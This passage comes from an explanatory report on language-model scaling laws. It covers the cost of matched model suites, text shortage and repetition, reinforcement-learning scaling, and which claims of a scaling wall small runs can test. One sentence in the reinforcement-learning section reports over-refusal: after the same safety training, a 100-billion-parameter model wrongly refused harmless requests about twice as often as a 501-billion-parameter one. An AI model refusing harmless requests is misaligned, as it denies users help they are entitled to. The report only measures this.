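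The figure for Delphi excludes the separate search for optimiser settings. Repeated runs make up a large share of the rest, since the three at 10²² FLOP alone add 30% of the largest run's compute. Training the largest model three times would have added 200%. Measuring run-to-run variation at the top of the range requires repeating the largest run, which is probably why so few suites do it.

A company that is already training a frontier model could add a matched ladder of smaller models for relatively little extra compute. A ladder below Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of what Meta used to train the model itself. That is still more than Marin's entire Hero Run, the largest run Marin has attempted. An outside group building the same suite would also have to train the 405B model, which would take nine-tenths of the total compute.

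### The price of the top run

Magic puts the cost of a run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP at about $0.5 million and a run ten times as large at about $4 million. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $25 million to $32 million, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

These are one developer's rounded prices, and they probably cover little beyond the chips' time in the final run. Another developer's spending suggests a higher total. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days for roughly $20 million, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. That is about $12 per chip per hour. Magic's price would be nearer $4 if its chips worked as fast as those in Marin's Hero Run. Arcee's figure may include staff, data and earlier attempts, which a suite would also need.

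Combining Arcee's rate with other developers' chip counts gives a price for compute. The Hero Run used 768 Nvidia GB200 chips for about 80 days, and Beam used 6,144 GB300s for just under four weeks. These estimates are rough because the chips are different models.

| Basis for the price | Per 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's larger run | $2.5 million | $25 million | $1.2 billion |
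| Magic's smaller run | $3.2 million | $32 million | $1.6 billion |
| Hero Run's chips at Arcee's rate | $7 million | $73 million | $3.7 billion |
| Beam's chips at Arcee's rate | $15 million | $150 million | $7.6 billion |

The estimates differ sixfold, which is too imprecise for a budget but precise enough for the question here. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $2 million and $15 million, which a well-funded non-profit could afford. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP might use up a start-up's venture capital (Arcee spent $20 million, about half of what it had raised). A run with as much compute as Grok 4 would cost more than $1 billion even at the lowest price in the table. Adding a smaller run at each factor of ten below that would cost another $140 million or more.

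Training at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is limited by chip availability as well as money, because the chips have to be available in one place for months. At the Hero Run's pace, its 768 chips would need 44 years to reach that total. Finishing in 90 days would take about 140,000 chips at the Hero Run's speed per chip, or 290,000 at Beam's. The same 768 chips could have repeated all of Delphi's sweep and held-out runs in under five days. Cost alone is therefore a good explanation for the absence of suites at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but a poor one for their absence at 10²⁴.

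### Text and trial runs

A compute-optimal dense model needs more text as it grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP trains about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens.

Reflection's data shows how hard that would be to supply. The company parsed 245 billion raw web pages, removed exact duplicates to leave 97 billion documents, and filtered these heavily. With its other sources, this gave 13.7 trillion unique tokens, a third of what the larger run would need. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens include repeats, averaging 2.3 passes over the computer code and 1.5 over the English web text.

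An open suite also needs public training text so that others can extend it. Marin built Delphi's mixture from three public collections. Some of Reflection's web pages came from third-party providers, and a proprietary program extracted the text, so outsiders couldn't rebuild the mixture from the technical report. A suite at frontier scale would probably need either a new public collection several times larger than Beam's or a lot of repeated text. Pythia's designers already had to account for repetition at 300 billion tokens.

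Large runs also need preparation that isn't included in their FLOP count. Larry Dial, who led the Hero Run's architecture work, describes the month before launch as a search for problems nobody had thought of. One was an error in a calculation split across several chips. In about one run in ten, it made the weights of the network's last layer collapse roughly once in 10,000 steps, so a short test would usually miss it. Another problem involved the table that converts tokens into numbers. When Marin multiplied that table's learning rate by 1.2, the largest spike in its gradient grew from about 6 times the typical size to 60 times.

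Finding a fix for each problem takes little compute, but it takes people's time, and the open projects have had few people. While Marin was training its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, the project was down to one full-time research engineer and a few doctoral students who helped. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes one researcher keeping that run going all summer, on 6.4 trillion tokens, while working mostly on other things. The run used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times as much as Delphi's largest run, and could have extended a suite if Marin had not had to change the architecture halfway through.

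### The ladders that developers keep

Companies that train large models build matched series of smaller ones to learn which changes to the recipe will still help at full size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this process in unusual detail.

Reflection trains models at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before the target of 23 billion. Every size in a test gets the same number of tokens per active parameter, and the ratio of width to depth stays constant. Reflection fits a power law with a floor to the losses of a baseline recipe. When an engineer proposes a change, such as different data or a new kind of layer, the team trains the changed recipe at each size and converts its loss into an equivalent amount of baseline compute. In the notation used earlier for the scaling law, the efficiency of a change that reaches loss L with compute C is

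CE = (1/C) × ((L − E)/A)^(−1/α)

An efficiency of 1 means no gain, and an efficiency of 2 means that the baseline would need twice the compute to reach the same loss. The invented recipe with a floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15 has a loss of about 2.708 at 10²² FLOP. A change that lowered the loss to 2.700 would have an efficiency of 1.08, so a reduction of 0.008 is worth 8% more compute. Reflection treats a change of less than 5% as noise. It accepts a proposal if the gain appears reliably across sizes and the change doesn't make training less stable or hurt other tests.

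Reflection found hardly any signal in models below 500 million active parameters, so public suites with most of their runs below that size may also be uninformative.

The final run repeats some sources many times, but a small run on the same sources would train mostly on fresh text, which would make the data look better than it is. Reflection therefore also cut the text available to each small run in proportion to its token count, so that every run made about the same number of passes over each source. A public suite that uses fresh text at every size can't show how repetition affects the curve.

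If Reflection trained its smaller models at Beam's ratio of about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, the 6-billion-parameter one used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That model, which Reflection trained to test ideas, would then have used twice the compute of the largest model in Delphi, but only about 7% of Beam's. Reflection says that Beam, at the top of a range spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute, matched its predicted performance. But Reflection measured loss on its own private sets of code and web text, so outsiders can't plot Delphi or Pythia on the same chart.

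Magic has a suite of four models, trained with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. It publishes their losses but not the models, so its results are a good example of what outsiders lose when a suite isn't released. The losses below are in bits per byte, and the last two columns show the gain adjusted to a tenfold step in compute, because the actual steps were 14-fold and 10-fold.

| Test text | Loss at 1.1 × 10²² | Loss at 1.6 × 10²³ | Loss at 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Gain per tenfold, first step | Gain per tenfold, second step |
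|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Research papers | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Maths reasoning | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.107 | 0.059 |

The gain roughly halved on all three kinds of text. With an exponent of 0.15, it should have shrunk by about 30%. An exponent nearer 0.3 would fit these two steps, but not the step below them, where the gains shrank much less. The largest run may, for example, have had a worse split between parameters and tokens, repeated more of its text or used settings that no longer suited its size. Magic lists the total compute of its own models but not their parameter and token counts (N and D), which an outsider would need to start checking these explanations.

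Neither company has much reason to release its ladder. The results show which of many possible changes are worth making, and a rival could use them without paying for the experiments. Magic attributes its gains to tens of small changes whose effects multiply. The small models have little commercial value, since their purpose is to predict a bigger one. Arcee is a partial exception, because it released two smaller Trinity models that were also steps towards the largest.

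### What customers want from a small model

The small models that companies do release are usually unsuitable for a matched-recipe suite, more because of running costs than secrecy. A developer pays to train a model and then pays again each time someone uses it.

Generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one (two operations per parameter instead of six), so a model that generates three times as many tokens as it trained on uses as much compute for generation as for training. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore train a smaller model for longer. The figures below, calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, describe three models with the same loss.

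| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per generated token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 7.3 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3.6 billion | 13 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the model's size takes 21% more training compute and halves the compute needed to generate each token. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 1.4 trillion generated tokens, which a popular service would reach quickly. Halving it again takes well over twice the compute, which takes longer to recover. The calculation leaves out memory and the compute used to process prompts, both of which also favour the smaller model.

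Marin notes that an overtrained smaller model may be preferable to a model from its own Delphi suite for heavy use. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba have improved small models further by training them on the outputs of larger ones. A company that also wanted a matched suite would have to train each small size twice, once with the matched recipe and once for its product. The matched runs would add little to total training compute, but they would produce models that perform worse than the ones the company sells.

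Open labs face the same pressure. Marin trained its Snowball model, which has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 per active parameter. Feuer (2026) calls it Marin's most successful pretraining run so far in *Post-Training in the Open* and says its base model beats Marin's 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the compute. Snowball used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as the 129-billion-parameter model. Comparing the two would be a useful test of different ways to split one compute budget, but Marin trained Snowball on a mixture with more code, which is easier to predict, and Dial warns that their losses are not directly comparable.

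### Who pays for open training

Marin has depended on donated compute. Its dense 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, donated through Google's TPU Research Cloud. Its developers explain in Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* that the project also relied heavily on preemptible machines, which Google can take back at short notice, to keep costs down. Open Athena, a non-profit that the investor David Siegel and three others founded in 2024, employs all the engineers who work on Marin full time. Hall says their number has grown from one to ten in a year.

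The compute for the Hero Run came from the charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin received the 768 chips on 15 July and had to finish by December, which left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Its main aim was to train the best model it could in that time. Dial writes that the team asked every week whether to launch or to spend another week making the chips run more efficiently.

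With the same gift, Marin could have trained a ladder with one run for each factor of ten in compute and a top run of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine-tenths of what the Hero Run used. It did something close to this with the four smaller runs it based its forecast on. According to Open Athena, the Hero Run is 300 times their size. Together, these models come closer than any other public set to a matched suite that reaches beyond 10²⁴ FLOP.

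The match is loose, however, because Marin kept improving the model as it trained. Dial's chart of the loss marks two changes to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Open Athena had announced in advance that it would make improvements, and treated the forecast as the least the model should achieve. This makes returns to scale harder to measure, because a final loss below the forecast could come from the improvements instead of the extra compute.

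The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes OLMo, has a larger and steadier source of money. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced that they would support its open models, with $75 million from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. If Ai2 spent all $152 million on one training run, it could buy between 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the prices above. That is around the level of Llama 3.1 405B and at most about a tenth of Grok 4's compute. But the money also has to pay for researchers and many smaller models. Ai2 has kept adding to the OLMo family, but not by scaling up the same recipe. Olmo Hybrid, demonstrated at Nvidia's 2026 GTC conference (Ai2, 2026), has a different architecture and so would start a new curve.

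## Which claims of a scaling wall can a suite test?

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that loss is no longer falling as fast as predicted, that the gains cost too much, that good text is running out, that progress now comes from other kinds of training, or just that the latest model disappointed them. A matched-recipe suite is good evidence on some of these claims but almost none on others. Researchers who lack a suite often compare models from many developers, which covers far more compute but mixes returns to scale with improvements in recipes.

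### Loss has stopped falling as predicted

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The remark drew attention because he had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. But "results" could refer to loss, test scores or commercial value, and only loss has a forecast precise enough to test.

A suite can supply that forecast, but testing it requires a large held-out run by someone who can afford one.

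The best reply to the claim is that the forecasts on record have mostly held. Delphi's held at 10²³ FLOP, Reflection says that Beam matched its forecast at about 3 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's chart shows GPT-4 close to its curve at about 2 × 10²⁵. But this record is probably biased, because a company whose largest run fell short has little reason to publish the miss. The closest thing to public evidence for the claim is Magic's losses, which improved by only about half as much with each further tenfold step. Outsiders can't check what caused that slowdown.

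Claims of a wall usually concern runs larger than GPT-4, for which no outsider has both a scaling curve and the measured loss. Even an outsider who had both would find it hard to interpret a small shortfall from the curve, because two curves that agree up to 10²³ FLOP can differ by 6% at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer whose large run fell short of its forecast could train smaller models with exactly the same recipe, including any changes made since the forecast. If the small models also came out worse than the old curve, the new recipe would be at fault. If they landed on the curve and only the large run missed it, the developer would have to check for bad settings or instability at the top size before concluding that scaling had hit a wall. One smaller run at each factor of ten below the large one would add only about 11% to the compute, so frontier developers could run this test. Outsiders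 would learn the result only if the developer published it.

### The gains are not worth the money

Toby Ord accepts that the scaling laws hold, but argues in his essay for Forethought that they describe poor returns on compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the 2020 law without a loss floor implies that the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists normally call a problem tractable when the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind.

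Ord finds the same pattern in OpenAI's results for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on a maths competition against the compute used in training and, separately, against the compute used in answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both plots, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last. Ord compares this with brute-force search, in which a program tries every possible solution.

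At Magic's price for its larger run, and with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million more and lowers the loss of a compute-optimal model by about 0.07. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ costs another $225 million and lowers it by about 0.05. Each unit of loss reduction costs about 14 times as much in the second step.

One reply is that recipes improve too. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. The combined effect is like a 12-fold yearly increase in compute. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, halving the excess loss takes about 100 times the compute. That would take just under two years at the combined rate, or a little over four from better recipes alone.

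Ord answers that better algorithms lower the constant in the scaling law but leave its exponent unchanged, so the next improvement is as hard to get as before. Researchers can test this part of his argument by fitting one curve to a suite trained with the old recipe and another to a suite trained with the new one. Chen and colleagues' comparison of architectures suggests an exponent only about 5% better, which only slightly weakens Ord's argument.

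The stronger reply, which Ord makes himself, concerns value. He thinks the scaling laws impressed Sutskever and Dario Amodei because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits included replacing much of human labour. If each model earns enough to pay for the next one, a developer can continue until power, chips or text runs out. Returns that grow faster than spending would also explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

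No suite can settle this disagreement, because a loss curve doesn't measure what buyers would pay. The same fall in loss can be worth very little or a great deal depending on where it happens. On GSM8K, for example, only Delphi's largest model scored well above the floor, though loss fell no faster at the step up to that model than at earlier steps. A buyer who needs math problems solved would pay for that improvement but not for the earlier ones.

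### Text is running out

Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at about 3% a year and the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year. A developer who quadruples compute needs about twice as much text for compute-optimal training, so demand for text would double every year. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* cites a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026.

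The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once, and the question is then how much a repeated token is worth. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) answered it by replacing the number of training tokens in the loss formula with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R/K)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and K is a fitted constant. If K were 15, four passes would count as 3.7 passes of fresh text and sixteen passes as 10.5, and the total could never exceed 16. In this formula, the benefit of each extra pass shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative.

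In practice it does. A model that rereads a small dataset often enough starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, with this report's letters for the other terms, the law is

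L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q + F × R × N/U

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and F is a constant that measures how badly the recipe overfits. The last term is zero for a single pass and grows with repetition, faster when a large model trains on little text. The full version has three more constants, which let the damage grow faster than linearly with the number of repeats, as it did in the experiments. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes.

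The formula implies that a shortage of text is a reason to train a bigger model. Training compute is 6 × N × U × (1 + R), so with compute and text both fixed, N × R equals C/(6U) − N. Raising N therefore shrinks the overfitting term, because a bigger model makes fewer passes over the text with the same compute. It also increases the penalty for finite training, since D falls.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the model each rule recommended, at two compute budgets, on 500 million unique tokens. The losses below are the logarithms of the perplexities they report.

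| Rule for dividing compute | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Loss | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (repeats count as fresh) | 390M, 8 passes | 2.94 | 700M, 10 passes | 3.02 |
| Effective data (2023) | 550M, 6 passes | 2.93 | 950M, 7 passes | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700M, 5 passes | 2.92 | 2.2B, 3 passes | 2.88 |

Under both older rules, loss rose when compute doubled. A developer following either rule would have hit a scaling wall and might well have blamed the shortage of text, even though splitting the same compute differently gave steady improvement.

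The newer law also predicts a false wall. Lovelace and colleagues held the learning rate fixed and fitted their main law at a single setting of weight decay. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, a law fitted that way to 100 million tokens predicts that loss is lowest at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and that more compute makes it worse. The paper instead set the learning rate and weight decay by the rules from its sweep, and used extra compute for ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. Loss then kept falling with compute, to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and under 3.20 at 10²⁰, compared with 3.35 for the earlier recipe at its best.

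Kim and colleagues went further and treated compute as unlimited. On 200 million tokens, the strong regularisation that stopped their models overfitting gave a fitted loss limit of 3.43. Ensembles of ever larger models had a fitted limit of 3.17, and the usual recipe, without that regularisation, would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. If demand for text doubles each year, a gain of that size would meet a little over two years of growth. The limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models already gave a gain equivalent to 3.75 times as much text.

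Researchers still dispute how much of the wall comes from the text and how much from the recipe. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a law with separate terms for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. For any fixed amount of text, the law implies a best model size beyond which loss rises even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues saw no such rise in models up to 140 times the compute-optimal size once they had tuned the regularisation for each size. The two findings are compatible if the best size depends on the recipe, and Bryant and Liu say that each fit holds for only one recipe. Their overfitting term also does not depend on how long the model trained, because they record the lowest loss at any point in training. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end, when the damage from repeating the text is greatest.

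Small runs can test the claim that a shortage of text limits scaling better than they can test other claims about a wall, because a developer can make text scarce on purpose. Reflection did this for Beam by cutting the text for its small runs in proportion to their length, a method that the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls data-limited subsampling. For example, a run with a hundredth of Beam's tokens would get about 36 billion unique tokens of code, so that it made the same 2.3 passes over its code as Beam.

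Scale also changed which text was worth repeating. Reflection sorted its English web text into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep, since keeping fewer means repeating them more often. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest size it tested, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest. It kept nine for Beam, which was much larger than any of the test runs. A developer who had tested only small models would have thrown away text that a large model could use.

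The simple form of Lovelace and colleagues' law explains why this kind of ladder should extrapolate well. Reflection keeps tokens per parameter the same at every size. With the number of passes also fixed, R and N/U are the same for every run, so the overfitting penalty is a constant that raises the floor of the curve without changing its shape. If a ladder used fresh text only at the small sizes, the penalty would appear only at the large sizes, which would look like a wall.

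The same formula suggests that text shortage is milder for large developers than the laboratory experiments imply. The quantity R × N/U was 8.8 for the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table and about 0.001 for Beam. A dense, compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters and make three passes over Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens. That gives 0.3, which is far more than Beam's value but a thirtieth of the experiment's. This comparison extrapolates a law fitted to models of at most a billion parameters by a factor of 2,000, and the full law doesn't depend only on N/U. Public suites can't yet test the extrapolation, because the ones that repeat text on purpose are tiny and Delphi's recipe doesn't repeat text on purpose.

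### Progress now comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning with many of the most important recent abilities, including long reasoning and tool use, and report that the compute used for it rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

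This claim doesn't imply that pretraining has stopped mattering, though people who make it often say so. Reinforcement learning may have been the better use of compute simply because developers had devoted so little to it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes roughly as much compute as a tenfold increase in everything.

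Delphi and Pythia stop at pretraining, so testing the claim takes a different ladder, in which models of several sizes go through the same reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, come close to one. They took the seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on the same set of maths problems with the same method, three times over. They call the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong its test loss, and found that it falls as a power law in compute:

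log L = −k(N) × log C + e(N)

The slope k grows with model size N as k(N) = k_max/(1 + N₀/N), so bigger models learn faster, but the advantage levels off. If N₀ were 8 billion, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model would learn at half the maximum rate, a 32-billion one at 80% of it and a 72-billion one at 90%. The formula, fitted to sizes up to 32 billion, predicted the slope for the 72-billion model well. The gains in efficiency flattened beyond 32 billion parameters, and at the start of training the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute.

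This may be a wall in reinforcement learning, but the design leaves room for other explanations. The formula has a built-in maximum, so any fit will find one. The held-out model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest fitted one. Tan and colleagues argue that only size varies, because the Qwen2.5 models share an architecture, but models with the same architecture can still differ in pretraining. When they repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models, the formula fitted just as closely, even though those models' starting points were not matched. Meta had made the two smallest by cutting down a larger one.

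Scores rose on easy and hard maths tests that the models had not seen but hardly moved on code and science questions, and the larger models' scores on logic puzzles fell. A curve for maths reasoning is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Khatri and colleagues studied compute at a fixed size. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the share of maths problems solved to an S-shaped curve:

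pass rate = r₀ + (r_max − r₀)/(1 + (M/C)^s)

r₀ is the pass rate before training and r_max the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and s sets how steep the rise is. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours they forecast the rest of a run of 100,000, and the forecast held. That is a twofold extrapolation, compared with Delphi's 275-fold one.

Their finding that the ceiling depends on the recipe is more useful for the argument about walls. When they calculated the model's last layer with higher numerical precision, r_max rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better on a small budget had lower ceilings. So a flat curve in reinforcement learning may mean only that the developer chose the wrong loss function or used too little numerical precision. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, which did much better, but its architecture differs from the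 smaller model's.

Reflection says that Beam kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau over more than 100 million attempts at tasks, but this result covers only one model at one size. The company made one comparison between sizes in post-training, in which it gave a 100-billion-parameter model and a 501-billion-parameter model the same safety training. The larger model wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often.

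Few other studies are comparable to these. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes how few papers exist on the subject, and reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly constant and studies how to divide it, including how large the model should be. This design resembles an equal-compute sweep for reinforcement learning.

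Longer reasoning adds another variable, the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy rising with that number, but not how the benefit changes with model size. A proper test would run several matched models, each at several reasoning lengths. Delphi is a poor starting point because all its models but the largest do badly even at school maths. An outsider would probably need a suite that reached 10²⁴ FLOP, with the same reinforcement learning then applied at every size.

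### New releases disappoint

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and took it as a sign that scaling was failing. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. If so, GPT-5's score reflects OpenAI's recipe and priorities, and is not evidence about whether a larger model would have been better.

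Even a release that does use more compute may use only a little more. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, doubling compute removes about 10% of the excess loss, while the 70-fold increase between early GPT generations removes 47%. Developers now release models every few months, so each one should look like a small improvement on the last even if returns are smooth. A suite is most useful here because it lets anyone who knows the compute of two models estimate roughly how much better the second should be from scale alone, and then check whether it falls short.

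Sara Hooker made a more careful version of the complaint in 2025. She argued that the link between scale and ability was becoming less predictable, and that bigger models no longer reliably beat smaller ones on open benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern on a public leaderboard and found that it depends on the test. They estimated the score that the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers.

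| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of the MATH benchmark | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 15% | 52% |

Small models already score near the maximum on the maths test, so a larger one has little room to improve. They still score far below the maximum on the knowledge test, where larger models keep a clear lead. A new model could therefore seem disappointing because the reviewer chose a test that smaller models had already mastered.

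Zhang and colleagues also found that among pretrained models from different makers, those trained with more compute often score lower than those trained with less. Comparing two such models will therefore often make scaling appear to fail.

### Comparing models across makers

To study scales that no suite reaches, researchers can fit one curve to models from many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with 77 pretrained models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), because they considered the three to five sizes in a typical family too few for a reliable forecast.

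Ruan and colleagues combined each model's scores on eight benchmarks into a few general measures of ability, the largest of which accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each model family, that measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They then predicted scores on a harder task from the general measures, using an S-shaped curve shared by all the families. This prediction doesn't require knowing a model's compute, so the method works even for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. They predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

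No public suite extends nearly that far. The middle step is the weak one, because the families gain ability at very different rates.

| Family | Gain in general ability for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.13 |
| Pythia | 0.17 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| Llama 1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama | 0.58 |

Pythia is by far the best controlled of these, and its return to scale is a third of Llama 2's. On the fitted lines, the largest Llama 2 model has an ability score of about 0.6. Pythia's line reaches that score only at more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over a thousand times what Meta used to train that model. Some of the gap must come from better recipes. Some of it comes from the small size of Pythia's models, since benchmark scores climb slowly near the floor. Pythia also trains every size on the same text. A regression can't separate these causes.

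Fitting one line against compute to all the families would be worse, because larger models also tend to be newer. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and better recipes multiply effective compute by another three, as in the estimates Ord cites, and that the true exponent is 0.15. Effective compute then grows 12-fold for every fourfold increase in compute. A regression on compute alone will give an exponent of 0.27. At that exponent, halving the excess loss would take 13 times the compute, when the true figure with a fixed recipe is about 100 times.

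The error can also make a scaling wall appear where there is none. If recipes stopped improving while compute kept growing, the pooled exponent would drop from 0.27 to 0.15, which would look like a fall in returns to scale even though they had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by splitting their models into periods and fitting a separate curve to each. They track the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. On four of their six tests, a curve fitted to one period matched the next to within two percentage points. On the hardest maths questions, this score kept rising for the same pretraining compute, so something else was driving the increase. They count only pretraining compute, so as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, their fits will include more of its effect in the apparent effect of pretraining.

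Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in line with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is strong evidence that AI progress has not stalled, but weak evidence about returns to scale, because the top models differ in pretraining compute, data, architecture, reinforcement learning and the length of their reasoning. The index would have risen in the same way if larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models and reinforcement learning had made up the difference.
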